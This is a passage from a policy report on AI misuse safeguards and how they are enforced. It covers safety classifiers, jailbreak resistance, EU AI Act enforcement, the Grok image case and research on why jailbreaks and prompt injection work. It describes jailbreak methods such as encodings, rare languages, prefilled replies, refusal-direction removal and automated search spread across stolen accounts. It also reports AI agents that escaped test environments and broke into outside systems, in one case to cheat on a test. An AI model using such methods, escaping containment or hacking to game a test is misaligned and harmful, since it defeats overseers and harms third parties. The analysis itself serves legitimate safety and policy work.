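Classifiers now need much less computation. The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described earlier, increased computation by almost a quarter. In a public contest in February 2025, four participants got past all eight of its challenges, one of them with a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor in which a light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. This cuts the computation to about a fortieth of what a single heavy classifier would need. The new system wrongly refused about 500 in every million ordinary requests, compared with 3,800 for the first version.

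In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the new system got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Outsiders also spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme before the launch of Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

A low refusal rate is harder to achieve in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two: prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as writing exploits. They also block a large fraction of the third, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, as a "safety margin". The fourth, ordinary defensive work such as debugging, is supposed to get through but is sometimes blocked.

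The wide margin makes jailbreaks less useful, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier is likely to reach only harmless material. It also causes more false alarms for honest users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions that trigger the safeguards at under 5% on average. That figure includes genuine attacks and counts sessions rather than individual requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, but it suggests a much heavier burden on honest users. A weaker model answers the blocked requests, which makes a false alarm less annoying than a refusal.

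*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking virology and toxicology work with dangerous uses. Fable 5.1 then blocked less defensive coding than its predecessor but was about as robust in Anthropic's automated hacking tests, so some of the earlier refusals had apparently added little protection.

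OpenAI also reports that, in its general safety tests, GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But it expected Astra's hacking safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

### What caused the gains

Four kinds of pressure could have made developers invest: binding law, voluntary frameworks, government testing and commercial interest. The dates rule out some explanations.

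| Date | Pressure on developers | Change in protection |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK AISI begins testing advanced models | |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | |
| 2024 to 2025 | | Expert time to break a leading model on biology rises from 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 applies | Anthropic reports cheaper classifiers with fewer false refusals |
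| May 2026 | | The Star reports that UK AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot |
| 9 June 2026 | | Fable 5 launches with no universal jailbreak found |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government restricts access to Fable 5 | Anthropic adds a new classifier by 30 June |
| August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | |
| September 2026 | | OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of jailbreak tests |

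Fines under the AI Act cannot have caused the 40-fold rise, because UK AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, ten months before the Commission could fine anyone. Companies may still have been preparing for the law, which had been in force since August 2024. Anthropic now has a compliance framework that cites the GPAI Code and California's law and includes testing by outsiders. But it worked with government testers before either applied, so the rules may have formalised what the company already did.

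Voluntary frameworks fit the pattern better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that all its members set out safeguards in their frameworks following the Seoul commitments. Biological weapons were among the main dangers in the early frameworks, and protection improved first in biology. OpenAI also reports that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards its own framework required. A company has an interest in describing its decisions this way, but a delay costs money, which makes the account more believable.

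Neither the law nor the pledges can explain why some companies' models are harder to break than others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the Seoul commitments and the GPAI Code's safety and security chapter, but Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking their models varied more than a hundredfold. Random testing found more universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 than in the older Grok 4.3, although the expert-guided biology attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5. Nobody was enforcing the rules yet, and each company seems to have chosen its own level of protection.

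Timm and colleagues ran that test in the week of 13 July 2026, about three weeks before the Commission's powers began, so it could serve as a baseline. If they repeat the same attacks on new models and the weaker companies have caught up, enforcement will be a plausible cause. Embarrassment at coming last on a public leaderboard will be another, and the test couldn't separate their effects.

Government testing has the most direct link to particular improvements. Davies described finding attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, reporting them and working with the companies on fixes. This shows that government testers helped fix specific vulnerabilities, but not how secure the models would have been without them, since the companies also employ their own testers.

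### The order against Fable 5

A government order in June 2026 is the clearest case of official pressure producing a new safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the government did not publish the order.

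Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says it trained a classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. The new classifier also wrongly flagged routine coding work more often.

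The pressure worked quickly, but only on one technique. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, in which case blocking Fable 5 kept little from attackers. The order can't have caused the larger investment, which came earlier. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. However, it had been in discussions with the government for weeks and may have expected scrutiny.

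Commercial interest gave reasons both to strengthen the safeguards and to relax them. Anthropic writes that it accepted more false alarms to make the model's other abilities widely available, so the safeguards helped it sell the product. Many users then complained that the safeguards were too broad, which gives a company that listens to such complaints a reason to relax them. On this evidence, company spending was the immediate cause of the gains, and frameworks and government testing are the most likely outside influences on that spending. Binding law has hardly had time to show an effect.

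### Which attackers the extra hours stop

Increasing the time experts need to develop an attack from ten minutes to seven hours stops people who act on impulse, copy an old trick from a forum or give up after a few refusals. It probably also stops many determined novices, who UK AISI expects would need far longer than its experts. But a professional criminal can spare seven hours, and a foreign government can assign a team for months.

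The extra time matters more to a professional if the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks quickly. If each jailbreak works for a day before the developer blocks it, an attacker who needs seven hours to find a replacement spends most of a working day on each further day of access, while one who needs ten minutes is barely slowed. Each failed attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the account. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, which the developer can't patch after release.

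Switching to another model can also be cheap. Anyone blocked by Fable 5's safeguards could have found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58, so those safeguards matter mainly for abilities that less protected models lack.

Those abilities don't stay exclusive for long. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards can provide a delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix software or prepare in other ways. A safeguard that makes misuse harder for six months has little value unless hospitals and banks use the time to repair their systems.

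### Automated attacks

Expert hours measure difficulty well only while experts have to do the work. If a program could search for jailbreaks as productively as one expert, 100 copies would do seven hours' work in about four minutes. Current programs are not generally that good. In the FAR.AI test, expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks far more often than random search, but almost anyone could already afford random search against the two weaker models.

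In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Its developers note that the search triggers many alarms before it succeeds. The technique may eventually get past a classifier that judges each exchange separately, but a company that counts alarms across an account could close the account long before then.

Defenders can also automate the search for jailbreaks, and they can start before a model is released. OpenAI attacked GPT-6 Astra with its latest automated testers and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to a protected model, tells it when a request has been blocked, and lets it return to an earlier point and try again. A developer can run such a search for weeks without having an account banned, then train its safeguards on the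 results.

Attackers can best evade account monitoring by spreading their search across many accounts, including stolen ones, so that no single account triggers many alerts. The developer then has to recognise that the accounts belong to one campaign. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated, as his own team's did each time defenders improved, and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

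## Are codes followed and laws enforced?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the same pledges but protect their models to very different degrees, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company does. Several groups have checked more directly by looking for evidence that companies kept each promise. There is less evidence on whether laws are enforced, because the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on advanced models until August 2026, and there have been only a handful of cases since.

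### Scores against the White House and Seoul pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had joined the White House pledge by then, up from the original seven. They turned the pledge's eight commitments into a rubric and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. On the promise to protect unreleased model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

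A zero means that a company published no evidence of security, though it may still have protections in place. Companies have some reason not to describe how they guard their weights, since the details could help a thief. But a company can name the standard it follows, or publish an auditor's conclusion, without revealing much. If it does neither, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping its promise.

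The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and by the end of 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded those twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate.

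These criteria go beyond what the signatories promised, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke most of its pledge. A framework is also only a plan, so a high score wouldn't prove that the company follows it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short initial safety report on it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and Google faced no penalty beyond the bad publicity.

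### Safety grades and the GPAI Code's signatories

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table shows each company's overall grade and what it had signed.

| Company | Overall grade | Seoul commitments | GPAI Code, first signatories (2025) |
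|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | C+ | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | D | Signed | Safety and security chapter only |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | Signed | Not on the list |
| Meta | D | Signed | Refused |
| DeepSeek | D | Not signed | Not on the list |
| Alibaba | D− | Not signed | Not on the list |

The companies that signed everything got the best grades. Signing may have changed their behaviour, but careful companies are also more likely to sign. The Seoul pledge on its own seems to make little difference, since Z.ai signed it and did about as well as DeepSeek, which didn't.

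The index covers much more than resistance to attack, including corporate governance and plans for controlling future systems, so a company could raise its grade without making its models harder to jailbreak. But the top four companies rank in the same order as in FAR.AI's July 2026 jailbreak tests. This suggests that the grades probably reflect more than good documentation, though four companies are too few to prove it.

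Disclosure may be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led study, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had changed the questions, which accounts for an unknown part of the fall. IBM scored 95, so companies evidently can disclose a lot if they want to.

Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI also signed the whole GPAI Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter that covers jailbreaks and theft, so its omission of the transparency and copyright chapters matters little for attacks. Meta objected in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

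Evidence that anyone follows the British code is hard to find. It has no list of signatories, and firms that follow it don't have to say so. European standards bodies have adopted its text, as described earlier, but that doesn't show how many firms apply it. Two years after the government consulted on the code, nobody can say whether the developer of the accountancy firm's email assistant is likely to follow it.

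### The Commission's first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission's AI Office could only ask for cooperation. In March, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). On 2 August, the Office gained the powers described earlier, from demanding documents to imposing fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect eight days later (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). They cover how a provider must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and a company's right to answer preliminary findings.

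Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company withdraw a model from the market, but if the company refuses, the penalty is a fine. Commentators disagree about whether the Office can remove a model, and both sides are partly right. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, counts restricting access among the new powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the Office can't do this and that fines are the most it can impose.

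The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents AI providers in dealings with the Office. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

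- how developers protect their models and the buildings and machines that hold them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These requests went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Some later reports merged the two groups, which made the security inquiry look broader than it was.

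The questions about monitoring and outside evaluators are directly relevant to misuse. None of the questions Virkkunen described covered how often attacks on a model succeed or how long an expert needs to break it. A company could therefore answer fully without revealing whether its safeguards work, although the Commission can follow up by testing the model.

A company that ignores a request receives a second one and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that Virkkunen repeated in a written statement on 1 September that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. By early December, the Commission had not announced a breach or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

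### AI agents that broke out of tests

The cases that have most tested the new powers arose during tests of AI models, not from outside attacks. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, as Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic then checked over 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, partly by exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic's staff had told the models that they were in a closed simulation, but a setup error had given them live internet access, according to Faegre Drinker.

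The incidents are failures of control and containment. No attacker had jailbroken these models or planted instructions for them to read, so the incidents provide no evidence about how well either company resists misuse. They do show how an authority learns of a problem and what it can do next.

The Commission learned from the companies, which had both briefed it by 31 July, two days before its powers began, as Foo (2026) reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These reports don't make clear whether the requests were new or the ones the Office had sent in August. One of Virkkunen's topics was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

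A larger difficulty is that the Act may not apply. It exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Scannell as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during testing as putting an agent into service. A Commission official answered that the Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

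The Commission also told MLex that it would assess each incident separately and that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing the model on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the current text is sufficient, because the exemption protects controlled experiments and these experiments were no longer controlled.

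The official's reading makes practical sense, since the harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the model was on sale. But it makes the law's application depend on where the damage occurs. If the agent had broken into a firm with no European customers, the Commission might not have had authority over the same lapse in containment.

The dispute does not affect most adversarial exploitation, which targets products already on the market, as when a customer jailbreaks a chatbot. The exemption could matter for attacks on unreleased models, such as the attempt to reach one of Anthropic's that followed the prompt injection campaign described earlier. If Scannell's reading is right, a developer's duty to secure a model may be uncertain in the months before release, when the model is most valuable to a thief.

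American authorities have used older laws. Bot Mutiny notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies on 14 October. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit. These laws apply whether or not a model was on sale, but mostly after somebody has been harmed.

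### Grok and the images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a photograph of a real person and, with a few plain words, get xAI's chatbot Grok to edit the image to undress them. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) traces the problem to an update of Grok's image-editing tools.

Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the figure for children as a minimum, but an estimate from a sample could be too high or too low.

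Authorities responded under whatever law they had.

| Authority | Legal basis | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | National internet and content rules | Blocked Grok around 10 January, then restored access within about three weeks |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January |
| California's attorney general | State law on intimate images and child abuse material | Ordered xAI to stop on 16 January |
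| European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February |
| Ireland's data protection authority | EU data protection law | Opened an inquiry in February |

X limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January and announced further restrictions five days later, before any of these authorities had completed an investigation. Blocked access and bad publicity seem to have worked faster than legal procedure, but Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still made such images in most of their tests.

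The Commission couldn't use the AI Act against xAI at the time. Its powers over model providers would not start for another six months, and the ban on tools that make intimate images without consent took effect only on 2 December 2026. xAI had signed the GPAI Code's safety and security chapter, but intimate images are not among the four risks that signatories must always assess.

The DSA did apply, because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services every year. X had published three reports on these risks. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

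Vergnolle concludes that Europe should enforce the rules it has before it adds more. The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening proceedings, which supports her view. But the DSA applied to Grok only because Grok was part of a very large platform. It places no such duty on a small nudifier website, so the new ban does fill a gap.

This case also shows a limit to the argument that rules require more than defences can achieve. Users did not need a jailbreak, and developers know how to make a model refuse a plain request to undress a child. Where a company has left out an ordinary safeguard, an authority can act without first settling hard questions about adaptive attacks.

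### Missing rules, missing staff and missing knowledge

Weak enforcement can have different causes that need different remedies. If no rule covers the conduct, only a legislature can help. If a rule exists but the authority has too few people to apply it, it needs money and time to recruit. If the authority has plenty of staff but doesn't know what result should count as a failure, it needs research.

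The EU's staff shortage has attracted the most attention. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating advanced models had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that it had 38, that the unit for regulation and compliance had 34, and that the whole AI Office had 145. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament earlier in the year that over 40 people worked on AI safety. The differences are small and may reflect the dates of the counts.

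The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The think tank Pour Demain recommends a supervisory staff of at least 160 by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

The EU AI Office may be limited more by the difficulty of hiring skilled testers than by its headcount. Outside testers spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1, so a few skilled people could attack every model with systemic risk several times a year. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found the Office advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Office can hire independent experts for an evaluation, but Lawfare notes that few are qualified.

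Most member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to set up their national authorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026). Those authorities, rather than the AI Office, will supervise most high-risk systems.

Britain has nearly the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and long experience in breaking safeguards, but no power to order a company to fix anything. No one, including the institute, has established how many hours of expert attack a model should withstand. The AI Office will face this question too when it evaluates a model.

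The table applies the three causes to the cases so far and to two attacks that an authority has yet to deal with.

| Case | Was a rule missing? | Was capacity missing? | Was knowledge missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images made by Grok | Partly: the DSA applied, but the AI Act's ban came later | Possibly: the DSA case is still open | No: refusing such requests is ordinary practice |
| Agents that escaped from tests | Disputed: the testing exemption may apply | Too early to judge | Partly: even the developers did not foresee the escapes |
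| Jailbreak of an advanced model on sale | No: Article 55 applies | Probably: few people can test such a model well | Yes: no agreed level of resistance exists |
| Hidden text in a CV | Yes, until the high-risk duties apply in December 2027 | Probably: many national authorities started late | Yes: no finished standard sets a test |

Fear of a trade dispute could also slow the Commission's investigations. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. If an investigation of X or OpenAI is slow, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are overworked or afraid of such a dispute, and hiring more staff would help only with overwork.

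### In defence of each kind of rule

Supporters of voluntary codes can fairly object to comparing real pledges with an ideal law. Twelve companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and the accusation against Google was possible only because the company had made a public promise. The codes have also given researchers a standard to score companies against. But the scores have been low, and the companies with low scores have mostly faced no consequences. Pledges seem to work best on companies that would be embarrassed to break them.

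Supporters of binding law can reply more simply that the Commission's powers over model providers are four months old. Other EU laws also began slowly. France imposed the first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million on Google, eight months after that law took effect. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X in December 2025, came more than two years after the largest platforms had to comply. Sending formal questions within three weeks was quick by comparison. The requests also avoided a problem that had stopped the Office in March, because a large provider that hesitates to share information now risks a fine.

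That defence will weaken with time. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was already reporting criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years, and urged the Office to focus on the few developers of the most capable models. The six months end in early February 2027.

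## What is known about why attacks work, and what rules could follow from it

Researchers only partly understand why attacks work, which makes it harder for the EU's AI Office to decide which safeguards to demand. Hiring more staff would not solve this problem. Critics of regulation fear that legislators who don't know the cause will require the wrong defence and make it hard to change. Supporters reply that governments have often made machines safer before anyone could fully explain how the machines failed.

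Researchers have five main explanations. They concern different weaknesses, so they support different rules.

| Explanation | Attacks it concerns | Rule it supports | Rule it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers use patterns people can't see | Adversarial examples | Report accuracy and robustness together | Rely on error-free training data |
| Safety training conflicts with helpfulness and covers too little | Jailbreaks | Test in every language and format the product accepts | Test a fixed list of requests in English |
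| Refusal depends on a small part of the model's behaviour | Jailbreaks, altered open-weight models | Check whole answers, outside the model | Count refusals as proof of safety |
| Models don't separate instructions from data | Prompt injection | Limit what an agent may do after reading untrusted text | Require a filter and treat it as sufficient |
| A few hundred documents can poison a model | Data poisoning | Record where data came from and check agents' actions | Cap the percentage of suspect data |

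### Patterns that people cannot see

An image classifier learns to use anything that helps it predict the right label, including visible features such as ears or a tail and faint textures that nobody would notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples work by changing these faint textures.

They define a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. Suppose a texture scores +0.3 on average for dogs (*y* = +1) and −0.3 for cats (*y* = −1), and an invisible change can move the score by 0.8. The average is normally 0.3, so the texture is useful. An attack can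 lower it to −0.5, so the texture is not robust and points to the wrong animal.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that an ordinary classifier mistook each one for a randomly chosen class. They then labelled each image with that class, so a clear picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images still labelled 63.3% of normal test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection where guessing would score 10%. The same method scored 87.9% on a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection. Ordinary training scored 95.3% and 96.6% respectively. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture.

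The team also ran a version in which all examples of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The classifiers still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, which counts against the objection that traces of the visible features might have leaked into the new labels.

Models trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore protects it less than a company might expect.

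The existence of such patterns is well established, but they don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use them from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of parameters. Another cause may be the way networks store information. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If a network stores three concepts as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, strengthening one by 1 weakens each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can therefore disturb one concept by changing another that overlaps with it.

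Stevinson and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that such overlap is enough to make a model vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports supporting experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Neither study establishes how much of a large commercial model's vulnerability comes from this overlap.

The explanation weakens the case for any rule that relies on clean data to produce robustness. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training data for high-risk systems to be representative and as free of errors as possible. The faint patterns aren't errors, so a provider could correct every label and leave them all in place. Asking staff to look for tampered images would not help much either. A radiologist can catch a wrong diagnosis by reading the scan independently, but not by checking whether the scan looks altered.

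A better-founded rule would require providers to measure robustness and accuracy on the same system and report both. A classifier that ignores faint patterns loses information that helps it classify ordinary images, so a provider may have to choose between robustness and accuracy, and buyers need to know which it chose.

### Safety training that covers too little

Jailbreaks need a different explanation, because the attacker usually doesn't have to hide anything from a human observer. Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two causes in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is that a model's training objectives can conflict. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. An attacker can attach a harmless-looking instruction to a harmful request so that the training to be helpful outweighs the training to refuse.

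The second cause is that a model learns its general abilities from a vast amount of text in many languages and formats, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training never included.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming. For every request, at least one of their attacks worked on each model. One attack wrote requests in a common computer encoding. GPT-4 could read it, but the less capable GPT-3.5 often could not, so GPT-4's added ability had created a new weakness.

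In another test, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79% of the requests when they tried several of these languages for each one, compared with under 1% in English. Developers have since added multilingual safety training, so these figures don't describe current models, but they show how large the difference in safety coverage between languages could be.

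Researchers still use this explanation, but they haven't settled whether it is right. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "a prominent hypothesis" and finds that the reasons for particular failures are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the coverage half of the explanation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and reports evidence for it. Nearly any jailbreak can be matched to one of the two causes after the fact, but the explanation is less useful for predicting which new attack will work.

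Even so, it is good enough to guide testing. A rule could require a developer to test safeguards in every language, file type and tool that its product supports, and to test again when it adds one. A company that can't afford to test fifty languages could block those it hasn't tested. Honest speakers of those languages would then lose access, so a regulator might prefer to help pay for shared tests.

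The explanation weakens the case for a rule that requires models to resist a list of known techniques tested one at a time. A model that resists each technique alone may not resist them together, and twenty techniques can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The explanation also weakens the case for a rule that rewards only refusals, because a developer could comply by making the model less willing to help, without teaching it to recognise more kinds of harmful request.

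### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training may also be too shallow. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

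One experiment used a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had no safety training and gave harmful answers to about 69% of harmful requests. When researchers started its replies with the first three words of a refusal, the rate fell to about 5%. The model could evidently continue a refusal almost as reliably as a safety-trained one, but it usually didn't start one on its own.

The reverse also worked. Normally, almost none of the safety-trained version's answers were harmful, but about 42% were when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. They then trained the model on examples in which it begins a harmful answer and then refuses, which reduced the rate to about 3%. So training can partly fix this weakness, at least against attackers who don't adapt to the fix.

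*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar concentration inside models. At each step, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. In each of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, a single direction in that space controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests and barely changed most of their other abilities. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests.

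In a later paper, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that can each control refusal. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that some jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal even though the model still internally represents the request as harmful. There is therefore good evidence that refusal is easy to switch off in many open models, but not that a single direction fully explains it. Outside researchers can't easily check closed models in the same way.

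Zhao's result gives developers a reason to monitor a model's internal signals as well as its words, since the signal that a request is harmful may remain after a jailbreak removes the refusal. More generally, a rule could require developers to check the whole answer with something other than the model that wrote it. Developers could also stop ordinary customers from writing the beginning of a model's reply, which some programmers find useful but few people need.

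A refusal score is poor evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals. A regulator should ask what the model can do without them. Refusal scores are more informative for closed models, but a test that checks only how answers begin could record a refusal when the model apologises and then helps anyway.

### No boundary between instructions and data

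The fourth explanation concerns prompt injection, which security engineers first compared to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the name to the database separately so that it can never run as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A language model doesn't process data separately from instructions, because it predicts the next token from all the text it has received. Developers can label an email as data or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying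 technology lacks. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

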